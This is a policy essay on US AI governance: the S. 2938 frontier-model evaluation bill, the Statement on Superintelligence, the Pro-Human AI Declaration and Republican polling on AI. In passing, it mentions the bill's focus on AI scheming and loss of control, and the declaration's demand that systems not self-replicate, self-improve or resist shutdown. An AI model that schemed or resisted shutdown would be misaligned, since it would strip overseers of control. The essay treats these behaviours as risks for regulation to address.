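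Forecasters had worried instead that compute thresholds would cover too many models. Kumar and Manning expected between 103 and 306 models to exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028. The research group Epoch AI warned that regulation based on training compute would have to cope with a large number of models or raise its threshold over time. That forecast and Anthropic's disclosure can both be right, because as computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold can cover many large but unremarkable models while missing a few that developers trained very efficiently.

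The secretary could propose a new definition by rule to correct the threshold, but the rule would take effect only if Congress approved it through a joint resolution enacted into law. The president could veto the resolution, and opponents could filibuster it because the bill gives it no fast track.

One argument for this arrangement is that Republicans who distrust federal agencies might refuse to let one decide which companies it regulates. The Judiciary Committee limited the attorney general's rule-making under the GUARD Act in much the same way. The drawback is that the definition could change only as quickly as Congress acted. The sponsors evidently foresaw this problem, because the secretary's plan must propose ways for oversight to keep up with "improvements in algorithmic efficiency", but the old number would remain in force until Congress acted on the plan.

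A better measure than computing is hard to find. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), considers pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed in November 2026 that laboratories base common limits partly on it. Loss is closer to a measure of ability than computing is, but it leaves out whatever a model learns during reinforcement learning, and Kaplan lists three drawbacks to using it as a limit. Legislators could combine several measures and cover any model that exceeded one of them. They could also cover all of a company's models once it passed a certain size, which would remove the incentive to train a model just below the line.

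### What a year of fines would cost

A developer that refused to take part for a whole year would owe at least $365 million. That would ruin most start-ups, but it would be only 3.65% of annual revenue for a company making $10 billion a year and 0.73% for one making $50 billion. The percentage would fall further as revenue grew, and Epoch AI has noted rapid revenue growth at OpenAI and Anthropic.

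The income from one model is the more relevant comparison for a company deciding whether to comply. If a new model brought in $3 million a day, its developer could pay the minimum fine and still keep two-thirds of the income, before other costs. A company might think this worthwhile if the programme would delay a release by months or if it feared its weights would not stay secret.

The $1 million fine is a minimum, though, and the bill sets no maximum. A rich company could be fined much more, although the text doesn't explain who would set the amount or how. Openly defying a federal law would also alarm investors and government customers. The law would work more reliably if the fine were a percentage of revenue, which would hurt large and small companies about equally.

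### The case for and against

Safety groups welcomed the bill. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), by a member of the technical governance team at Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the bill "an exciting step" and finds only a handful of small problems. The paper praises the disclosure rule, because the government would learn how companies build the most advanced systems, and the focus on scheming and loss of control. It also praises the mention of nationalisation, which it takes as a sign that the sponsors take superintelligence seriously.

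Soares supports S. 2938 even though he wants an international ban on research towards superintelligence and the bill would not forbid any company from pursuing it. He concedes that the bill alone would not prevent the premature development of superintelligence, but thinks it would help later by equipping officials to test models, setting a precedent for imposing burdens on AI development, and strengthening the United States' position in negotiations with other governments. He suggests adding a requirement that the secretary's plan cover development abroad, most likely through international agreements.

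The author's other criticism is that disclosure before deployment does nothing about a model that becomes dangerous during training or while the developer uses it internally. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan's charts included three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, that Anthropic had not released. The November model was clearly more capable than Anthropic's best public model. The ban on deployment would not affect any of the three while they stayed inside the company.

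Under the bill, anyone who takes steps to start a covered training run is already a covered developer, and the secretary can request information about the system from then on. However, the bill does not require developers to announce the run, so officials would have to find out about it before they could request information. Adding a sentence that requires notice would solve most of this problem for models above the threshold.

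Americans for Responsible Innovation endorsed the bill on broader grounds. In *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, MacKenzie quotes its president, Brad Carson, as arguing that if Silicon Valley is right about what it is building, Congress needs to get serious about oversight that protects "our national security, our families, and our workforce". People sceptical of superintelligence can accept this argument because it starts from the companies' own claims, and families and the workforce are familiar populist concerns.

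The libertarian magazine Reason argues that Hawley's bills would force developers to spend time and money "bubble-wrapping" their tools when they could be maintaining American dominance in AI. It also considers the fear of imminent job losses overblown. The cost of S. 2938 to the biggest companies looks modest, since several of them agreed in 2026 to give the government early access to their models anyway. The cost would be heavier for a small firm that modified a large open model. The bill would also have officials study AI's effect on labour markets, which people who doubt the predictions of job losses might welcome.

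Handing over the weights is probably a more serious worry for the companies. The programme could end up holding copies of every leading American model, so a thief or foreign spy would need to break into only one institution. Safety advocates have reason to share this concern, because nobody can take back a stolen model. However, the department's laboratories may well guard secrets better than a technology company does. Nothing in the bill prevents testers from working on the company's own computers, which would make copying the weights unnecessary.

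Critics and supporters largely agree about where the bill would lead. Chemical Facility Security News accepts that the bill gives the department no regulatory power over developers, but calls it a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would be "certain to morph" into active regulation. MIRI's author hopes for the same outcome and describes the plan for Congress as the possible start of an iterative process of government oversight. That outcome is not certain, because each further step needs a new law and the programme expires after seven years. But an agency with test results and an annual duty to recommend stricter rules would keep pressing for them. For someone who opposes federal licensing of AI, that is a good reason to vote against the bill, even though the bill itself does not impose licensing.

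### In the Commerce Committee

The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and no later committee action is on record. Ted Cruz, who wrote the Senate's version of the moratorium, chairs the committee and controls its agenda. The White House was also unsympathetic from the start. FedScoop noted that the two senators proposed the programme while Trump was moving away from his predecessor's emphasis on safety.

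Senator Marsha Blackburn became the bill's first supporter on the committee when she joined as a cosponsor in March 2026. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggested that, as a subcommittee chair, she might have enough influence to get it considered, but that industry opposition could still stop it. Her own priority was a much larger law, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which she had published in draft the day before. Her office's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents it as "one rulebook" in place of a patchwork of state laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's provisions on model evaluation in her office's *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*. She may see S. 2938 mainly as a component of that law.

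On paper, the bill could get through the committee. According to LegisLetter, the committee has 28 members, 14 of whom are Republicans who have not cosponsored the bill. With Blackburn, that makes 15 Republicans and 13 Democrats. If every Democrat voted for the bill, Blackburn's vote would produce a tie, and one more Republican would be enough to send it to the floor. The Democrats might prefer their own text, however. Maria Cantwell, their senior member on the committee, published principles for AI regulation in October 2026 that include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

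Hawley and Blumenthal tried to bypass the committee in September 2026 by pressing congressional leaders for a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). If the bill expires with this Congress on 3 January 2027, they can reintroduce it in the next one. A new bill could set a different threshold from the start, without needing a joint resolution to change it.

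## The superintelligence statement and the Pro-Human AI Declaration

Hawley and Blumenthal's frontier bill would have officials draft options for dealing with superintelligence. About three weeks after they introduced it, on 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which demands that nobody build superintelligence for now. Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed it alongside some of the world's best-known AI scientists. In March 2026 the institute published the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a longer text that also covers children, monopolies and company liability. In both documents, populists endorsed the safety advocates' central demand, which none of Hawley's bills contains.

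### Two conditions for lifting a ban

The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus ..." and "strong public buy-in".

The ban would apply by default, without anyone having to prove that superintelligence is dangerous. People who want to build it would need both scientific agreement that it is safe and public support. The AI LEAD Act, by contrast, would let a company release a product first and pay for any harm afterwards.

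The word "will" makes the condition strict, because scientists would have to agree that developers would actually build superintelligence safely, not just that a safe method exists. If one laboratory published a convincing method but a rival in a hurry ignored it, the condition would remain unmet.

The sentence does not specify who would impose the ban, in which countries, or how an inspector would recognise a project that broke it. An introductory paragraph describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses a looser definition, under which the AI need only outperform all humans at "most" such tasks. A system that did so at three-quarters of them would meet the release's definition but not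 the statement's.

Signatories disagree about whether the superintelligence statement calls for a ban. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". Both readings fit the text, which would amount to a ban today because nobody can meet its conditions, and to a safety requirement if somebody ever could.

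### Who signed, and who did not

The organisers wanted names that would carry weight with Trump's supporters. O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, described the inclusion of Bannon and Beck as an attempt to appeal to the MAGA movement while White House staff were trying to reduce limits on AI. Two prominent evangelicals signed too. Walter Kim is president of the National Association of Evangelicals, and Johnnie Moore was one of Trump's earliest supporters and advisers, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. (Transformer's publisher receives money from the institute.)

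Other well-known signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the Pope's AI adviser Paolo Benanti, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, also signed.

The religious signatories gave different reasons. Moore called superintelligent machines immoral and "completely unnecessary" as well as dangerous, which would justify a permanent ban. Kim objected to a race to build them "without clear and morally informed parameters", so he might accept superintelligence if such parameters existed. Bannon and Beck did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, according to The Star's *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025).

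The tech right did not sign. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* notes that the organisers published comments by five people who had not signed: David Sacks, Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI. Altman and Amodei had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023, which did not ask their companies to stop anything. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told O'Brien that he had written to the chief executives of all major American developers but didn't expect them to sign. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan dismissed the text as a "Stop AI" letter.

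Gizmodo counted more than 1,300 signatories in its early report. By 26 July 2026 there were 71,390, more than twice as many as signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause. People could sign on the institute's website or through Ekō, a campaigning group that supplied 5,000 of the names. In the forum post *Statement on Superintelligence*, plex (2025) suspected that Ekō checked signatures less carefully. For an earlier open letter, the institute verified email addresses, filtered out duplicates and had staff review the names. The total would still exceed 66,000 without Ekō's names, but it does not show how many signatories are conservatives.

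### The New Orleans meeting

The declaration took more preparation. About 90 people met at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans from 26 to 28 January 2026, and none knew who else was coming until they walked into the room. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) describes church leaders and conservative academics sitting next to union representatives. MAGA commentators and the progressives who had recruited Bernie Sanders to run for president also attended. Joe Allen of Humans First said Tegmark had invited him both to New Orleans and to an earlier trial meeting in Manhattan.

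The institute deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Its 2017 conference at Asilomar, California, had produced 23 principles for AI research, which Altman and Musk supported. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's Futures programme, told Nguyen that corporate interests tend to dominate such events because of their size and money. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, said that former colleagues now ran companies racing one another, and that the US government, the only body able to restrain them, was backing them.

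Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, writes that the gathering was meant to "ratify" a declaration that emerged from several workshops. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, helped draft the declaration but could not attend. About 85 people, or 94% of attendees, approved even the least popular position. This is weak evidence of wider agreement, because the organisers chose the guests and had prepared much of the text beforehand.

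The Future of Life Institute's web page for the meeting has a text almost identical to the published one, except that it lists one principle twice. If that is the version the guests received, they changed very little.

Some guests did not endorse the result. The same page lists two staff members of the Heritage Foundation, which had opposed the moratorium, and one each from the American Civil Liberties Union and the progressive Roosevelt Institute. Neither they nor their employers were on the list of endorsers on 12 May 2026. They may have objected to something in the text, or their employers may avoid joint statements.

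### Thirty-three principles

The institute published the declaration on 4 March 2026 with the support of more than 40 organisations. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) groups its 33 principles under five themes:

| Theme | Some of the strongest demands |
|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists and the public are satisfied; require an off-switch for powerful systems |
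| Avoiding concentration of power | Allow no AI monopolies that concentrate power; give AI companies no government bailouts |
| Protecting the human experience | Test chatbots before release for harms such as increased suicidal thoughts; label AI content that people could mistake for human work |
| Human agency and liberty | Never grant AI systems legal personhood; let people delete their data from training sets |
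| Responsibility and accountability for AI companies | Make developers liable for defects; create criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm or prohibited systems aimed at children |

The first theme demands that developers not design systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. This demand is stricter than the ban on superintelligence because it has no conditions for lifting it. It would permanently close one likely route to superintelligence, in which a machine builds its own successors.

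Another principle calls for review before development of highly autonomous systems that are not obviously controllable, by reviewers with "genuine authority to understand, prohibit, and override". Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938 gives officials no power to prohibit anything, so an endorser who supported that bill would be accepting less than the declaration calls for.

The declaration attracted more conservatives than the names in the first headlines suggested. The Future of Life Institute's list in May included these people from the right:

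- Bannon, Beck and Allen
- Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies
- Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI
- Geoffrey Miller, who had spoken at the National Conservatism Conference
- Ryan T. Anderson, president of the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank, and his colleague Clare Morell
- Jeff Denham, a former Republican congressman from California

The religious leaders on the list included Kim, Moore, Kelly Monroe Kullberg of the American Association of Evangelicals, the Catholic priest Michael Baggot and several rabbis. The Institute for Family Studies, Humans First and Moore's Congress of Christian Leaders endorsed it as organisations. No sitting Republican member of Congress endorsed it. An elected Republican would have had some reason to hesitate, since Toscano used the launch to accuse both the federal government and Silicon Valley of a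 "transhumanist project" to supplant the human person.

On the left, the teachers' federation, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Progressive Democrats of America signed. The institute at first told reporters that the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, had also signed, but only the AFL-CIO's separate Tech Institute had, and Nguyen corrected her article. By May the list had more than 200 organisations, though some were tiny businesses and several appeared twice.

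### How firmly each text binds a signatory

The declaration makes far more demands that an observer could check than the statement does, such as criminal liability for executives and a requirement that chatbot makers test for suicidal thoughts. A voter could compare a politician's record with its 33 principles and find, for example, that the AI LEAD Act would meet much of the demand for developer liability. The statement makes one demand, and a signatory could break with it only by working on superintelligence or supporting those who do.

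Signing the declaration is a much looser commitment, however. Its signatories agree only "with the spirit of the following principles", according to the institute's document, and the institute alone signed the preamble. An endorser could therefore reject any single demand. The Project Liberty Institute, which works on technology policy, supported the declaration's "animating vision" but said that some provisions on liability and competition needed more work.

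The website where people endorse the declaration omits the line about the "spirit", so some endorsers may believe they accepted every principle, and others may have accepted one without noticing it. Ekō is trying to gather a million names on the *Pro Human Declaration* page, where supporters back the five themes by title. The page does not mention superintelligence.

Everyone who signed the superintelligence statement accepted a prohibition, so Bannon's signature on it is better evidence that he shares the safety advocates' central demand than his endorsement of the declaration is. His reasons may still differ from theirs.

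The declaration's ban is also slightly weaker. It requires scientists to agree that superintelligence "can be done safely and controllably", while the statement requires them to agree that it "will" be. One convincing method for building it safely might therefore satisfy the declaration, even if nobody could be sure that every developer would use it.

Neither text mentions state laws, although the partners had cooperated most on preemption. The Pro-Human AI Declaration opposes exempting AI companies from oversight, so it is presumably incompatible with a moratorium like the one proposed in 2025. But someone could endorse both documents and still vote to override state laws if federal rules replaced them.

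### "Control" and "public buy-in"

When safety advocates say "control," they usually mean that operators can stop and correct a machine, while populists also care about who the operators are. The declaration handles this difference better than the statement does because it covers overriding a system and concentrated power under separate themes.

"Strong public buy-in" is harder to define. The text sets no percentage and does not specify whether a poll, an election or an act of Congress would count. Polls that the institute released with the statement found little support for unregulated development, but poll results can change in a month. A populist might reject a vote in Congress as the work of industry donors. The partners could also disagree about which public matters. An America First conservative would probably mean American voters, but an advocate of an international ban might mean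 everyone a superintelligence could harm.

A reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions for lifting the ban. People usually come to accept an invention by using it, but nobody could use a superintelligence until the ban ended. Taken strictly, the second condition, public acceptance, could therefore make the ban permanent, which Allen would welcome.

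The scientific condition has a similar gap, because no institution is responsible for declaring a consensus. Populists who distrust experts can easily accept the condition while scientists are warning against superintelligence, but they would have much less reason to defer to the same scientists if those scientists announced that it was safe.

### Whether a ban needs a threshold and an enforcer

Dean Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, made the most detailed criticism. Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, reports that Ball called the statement counterproductive and silly. Ball argued that any workable version of the policy would be much less pleasant to sign, and he could not see how existing research would continue if developers had to prove safety first. He thought the vague wording hid these drawbacks.

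Tegmark replied that campaigners could rightly demand a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to carry out. He has a point, because an inspector can see a child at a machine, whereas a developer may not know how capable a model is until after training it. A ban on superintelligence would therefore need a measure that can be applied before training, such as the computing threshold in S. 2938, but several leading models probably fall below that threshold. Mowshowitz would forbid any action with a substantial chance of directly bringing about superintelligence, but somebody would have to estimate that chance.

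Tegmark's comparison justifies making the demand before the details are worked out, because signatories can agree that superintelligence would be unacceptable and argue about the rule later. But the comparison does not show that a good rule can be found.

Ball also said that he would have kept quiet if the statement had called for a permanent ban. That surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, who had assumed that the drafters added the conditions to win over people like Ball. Mowshowitz doubts that Ball would have stayed silent. If Ball meant it, the drafters provoked a critic on the tech side by adding the conditions that separate their position from Allen's.

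He also objected on enforcement grounds, arguing that somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible unless the world coordinated to prevent it. He thought such coordination would create an organisation with almost unchecked power, which he considered worse. Krishnan endorsed this argument, which could also appeal to populists, many of whom distrust international bodies.

Tegmark's answer to O'Brien was to stigmatise the race to superintelligence until "the U.S. government just steps in". That would provide enforcement in the United States but not in China. Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, another signatory, argued that the two countries could cooperate because Xi Jinping had sought an agreement with Biden to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. However, both governments could easily make that promise, since neither had much to gain from giving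 a machine such a role. A promise to give up superintelligence would require a far greater sacrifice and be harder to verify. The writer Scott Alexander defended the statement by arguing that people can declare what they want first and design the policy afterwards.

### What conservative signatories did next

Many people have signed open letters about AI and then done nothing, or acted against what they signed. Musk, the best-known signatory of the 2023 letter calling for a pause, was quietly founding his own AI company at the time, and none of the major developers paused. Tegmark replies that companies cannot stop alone because they fear a rival will overtake them. He therefore wants to change what the public and the government will tolerate, which does not depend on the companies' signatures.

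Weingarten told Nguyen that her union can put only so much pressure on lawmakers, but that a group that includes other unions, churches and some conservatives would make them nervous. To build such a group, she said, "you start with a statement of principles". Allen thought that such a document could inspire a movement, but that no amount of money or media could engineer one.

If the names carried weight, the people behind them should have gone on to do something. Six conservative signatories have later acts on record:

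| Signatory | Signed | Later acts |
|---|---|---|
| Steve Bannon | Both texts | Joined the May 2026 letter urging Trump to require review of powerful models; gave a statement for the institute's Pro-Human Assembly in September |
| Glenn Beck | Both texts | Endorsed the declaration four months after signing the statement |
| Johnnie Moore | Both texts | Endorsed the declaration, as did the organisation he leads |
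| Walter Kim | Both texts | Endorsed the declaration; joined the list of speakers for the assembly |
| Joe Allen | Declaration | Spoke for government intervention at a debate in Dallas in September 2026 |
| Brendan Steinhauser | Declaration | Signed the May letter; praised the model-testing provisions in Blackburn's draft law |

Bannon and Steinhauser asked the government for a specific measure that could catch a dangerous model. Allen campaigned, and Kim agreed to appear in public, according to *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026). Beck and Moore's recorded act is another signature. These six were listed because they took some further action, so the tally cannot show how many other conservative signatories took none.

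Signing probably had little effect on what the most active people did, since Bannon and Steinhauser's group had both opposed the moratorium before either text existed. Moore and Kim, however, lead religious organisations whose main work is not technology. Their signatures could persuade churches that would ignore a computer scientist to listen to safety advocates.

The organisations behind the declaration have done more than most of the individuals. Aguirre helped found the Pro-Human AI Coalition, in which more than 50 organisations plan to coordinate their policy work, and the institute ran an advertising campaign on similar themes. Five days after the declaration appeared, the institute announced that Governor Ron DeSantis had directed Florida agencies to work with it on training crisis counsellors and creating a form for reporting harm from AI. DeSantis had not endorsed the declaration,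 but the arrangement gave the institute a working relationship with a prominent Republican.

Humans First lobbied in Florida too. Spitfire News reports that a group led by Amy Kremer went to the office of the state's House speaker to demand that he pass the Florida AI Bill of Rights. The bill, which the state senate had approved, would require a parent's permission before a child could open a companion chatbot account. The speaker had said the House would not vote on it.

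The specific measures in this record are reviews of new models and protections for children. In the acts listed in the table, none of the six signatories asked for a law against superintelligence, the only demand that both documents share.

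## What Republican voters think about AI

Polls suggest that the central demand of the Pro-Human AI Declaration is popular among Republicans, although no sitting Republican member of Congress endorsed it. Most Republicans want the government to keep AI under human control, and about half have little or no confidence in the companies building it. However, very few Americans of any party name AI as the reason for their vote, and Republicans have become less worried about AI than Democrats since Trump returned to office.

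### Concern about AI and its makers

Groups with a stake in the results pay for many AI polls, so independent pollsters deserve more weight. Two independent pollsters, Pew Research Center and AP-NORC, recruit their panels at random. AP-NORC is a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago.

In June 2025 Pew asked people whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Republicans and Democrats answered almost identically, with about half of each more concerned than excited (Anderson and Bishop 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). Tech Brew (2025) listed similar findings from three other sources, including the AI Policy Institute, which advocates safety measures.

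By 2026 the parties had moved apart on several questions. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) describes a September AP-NORC survey in which Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to object to the pace of development. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that the parties also differed on whether it matters that the United States leads the world in AI. They differed on data centres too, and Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) includes figures on local opposition from researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. On jobs, The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* reports a survey for the Annenberg Public Policy Center. *Trump and AI*, a one-page set of results, is the weakest of these sources because it comes from an online poll and names no sponsor.

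| Pollster and date | Sample | View measured | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2025 | 5,023 adults | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 50% | 51% |
| Pew, February 2026 | US adults | Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 53% | 65% |
| Annenberg, February–March 2026 | Employed people among 1,330 adult citizens | Somewhat or very worried that AI will cost them their job or hours | 32% | 50% |
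| Pew, June 2026 | 3,488 adults | Extremely or very important that the US leads on AI | 54% | 34% |
| UMass Amherst, August 2026 | 1,000 adults | Oppose building data centres in their community | 52% | 76% |
| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Put safety ahead of innovation | 73% | 80% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast | 54% | 76% |

Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it, so its Republicans are a broader group than people who call themselves Republican.

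Messages about jobs did best in the tests by Trippenbach and colleagues, yet only a third of employed Republicans fear for their own jobs. Some may worry about other people's jobs or their children's. In the AP-NORC poll, similar shares of Republicans and Democrats said that protecting workers should be an important government priority.

### Safety rules, a pause and state laws

Support for safety rules is so broad that it must include most Republicans. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, found that 86% of adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. If Republicans make up 30% of adults, 53% of them would have supported the rule even if all 14% of respondents who did not support it were Republicans. The real share is almost certainly higher,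 because some of those respondents must have been Democrats or independents.

There is much less evidence on support for a ban. Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety. Another 47% chose to slow development. The option to stop resembles the Statement on Superintelligence, but it would cover powerful systems in general, including ordinary frontier models, and would let work resume after an evaluation, without a scientific consensus or public approval. A ban limited to superintelligence might get more support because it wouldn't affect the chatbots people use now.

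A ban would probably face more resistance among Republicans if the question mentioned China. More than half of them put a high value on American leadership in AI, and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to stress competition with other countries. The Quinnipiac question presented slower development as the tradeoff for safety standards but did not mention a rival pulling ahead. Conservative men in the Engagious focus groups objected to regulation for that reason.

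Voters' views on state laws are also hard to establish. The best evidence is still Toscano and Stone's experiment, in which backing preemption hurt Republican candidates in Trump's strongest states. However, Pew found that in March 2025, 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats. Voters who trust Washington under Trump have less reason to insist that states keep their own rules.

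### Agreement and priority

The Pro-Human AI Declaration's own poll found that 83% of respondents want humanity to stay in control of AI. The sponsor had an interest in a high number, but in an independent AP-NORC poll, roughly eight in ten adults also called human control an extremely or very important priority for the government. However, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the Seismic Foundation found the public ranks existential risk last among its worries about AI.

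Voters can support human control of AI and still rank extinction low among their worries, because the two survey questions measure different things. A person can agree that humans should stay in control, and agree with a dozen other aims in the same survey, without giving anything up, while a ranking makes them choose. If every voter in a town worried most about jobs, then relationships, then extinction, a pollster could still find unanimous support for human control.

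Quinnipiac's September poll shows the effect within a single sample. In a question about that danger alone, 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When asked to compare dangers, only 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents harming humanity, while 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm. The greater concern about people suits the populists, whose complaint is mostly about who holds the power.

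The agreement figures indicate that a Republican senator is unlikely to lose many supporters by voting for testing of frontier models. The ranking shows that few voters would reward the senator for leading on the issue. Few would notice if the bill died in committee, though AI companies and their donors would. That imbalance may help explain why S. 2938 has two Republican sponsors while the public backs much tougher rules than the bill contains.

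Post-election polling showed the same mixed picture. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports results from Cygnal, a polling firm that usually works for Republicans. AI came last among the reasons for people's votes, at 1%. But when the firm asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug makers. Republicans might prefer to hear that AI did not hurt them, but the second result is unwelcome to much of the party's leadership.

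### Two ways to ask which party voters trust

In late September 2026, AP-NORC and Quinnipiac each asked which party would handle AI better. AP-NORC counted "neither" and "both equally" as answers. Quinnipiac asked registered voters to name a party and recorded "no difference" only when they volunteered it (Quinnipiac University Poll, *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House*, 2026).

| Answer | AP-NORC, all adults | Quinnipiac, registered voters |
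|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 23% | 42% |
| Republicans | 21% | 29% |
| Neither | 39% | – |
| Both equally | Nearly 20% | – |
| No difference | – | 13% |
| No opinion | – | 16% |

The Democratic lead is 13 points in one poll and two in the other. The different samples may explain some of the gap, but most of it probably comes from people with weak preferences, who pick a side when a pollster gives them only two. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a New York Times/Siena poll earlier in the month showed Republicans with a small edge.

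Ortutay and Sanders report that only about half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI, and roughly three in ten trusted neither party. Voters who trust neither party matter most for the alliance, because they are a natural audience for people like Bannon, who attack the industry without asking anyone to trust Democrats.

Question wording also changes how cautious Republicans appear. In the same month, 54% of them said AI was developing too fast and 73% put safety ahead of innovation. The safety question has people choose between two abstract goods, and few want to rank safety below something else. The speed question has them judge what is happening now, and a person who values safety may think companies are already providing it. Campaigners who quote only the 73% would overstate how many Republicans want companies to slow down.

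### Republican opinion since Trump's return

From 2021, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say they were more concerned than excited about AI. Anderson and Bishop report that between 2023 and June 2025 this share fell from 59% to 50% among Republicans and rose from 46% to 51% among Democrats. *Trump, Big AI go all-in together* (Basu, October 2026) describes Trump and the AI industry as so closely tied that neither could disown a failure.

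Two other Pew questions, about confidence in the government and in AI companies, also cover both parties before and after Trump's return. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* compares 2024 with February 2026:

| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
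| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

Distrust of the companies stood at 59% of all adults in both years, but the gap between Republicans and Democrats grew from one point to 12. Republicans went from being 16 points more sceptical of government than Democrats to 13 points less sceptical.

Party loyalty explains much of this shift. The larger swing came on the question about government, which changed hands in January 2025, and Democrats moved further than Republicans. Republicans could also have warmed to AI because they started using it, or because the jobs they feared losing had not yet disappeared. The fall in Republican concern after 2023 may have begun before Trump took office. If so, his embrace of the industry cannot be the whole cause.

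Later polls by other organisations found similar results, though none used Pew's wording. The Washington Times (2026) reported in May that 44% of Republicans had become more positive about AI over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats. In early October, Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably, with Republicans more favourable than average. The 22-point gap between the parties that AP-NORC found in September was the widest on any question about worry. Age may explain part of the gap, since people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60, and Republicans tend to be older.

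The polls are less clear on whether the warnings and accidents of the summer of 2026 reversed the trend. There is no earlier figure to compare with AP-NORC's 54%. When Pew Research Center (2026) repeated its question in late June, 52% of all adults were more concerned than excited, up two points in a year. But the parties could have moved in opposite directions within that national figure, as they did in the confidence figures. AP-NORC finished interviewing on 28 September, the day before Trump and the companies signed the Accord.

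Republicans have not simply adopted Trump's position on AI. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of them approved of his performance as president, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI, while 42% were unsure and 18% disapproved. Although 73% put safety first themselves, 42% thought that Trump put innovation first, so at least 15% must want safety first and believe that he does not. Those who are unsure could follow Trump once he makes his position clearer, or follow a populist critic. The pollster interviewed only 1,007 people in all, so the figures for Republicans are rough.

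### What the exit poll cannot show

In NBC's exit poll for the November 2026 midterms, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Gage. An NBC poll a few weeks earlier found that only 3% considered AI data centres the most important issue facing the country. The results are compatible because a voter can have several major factors but only one top issue.

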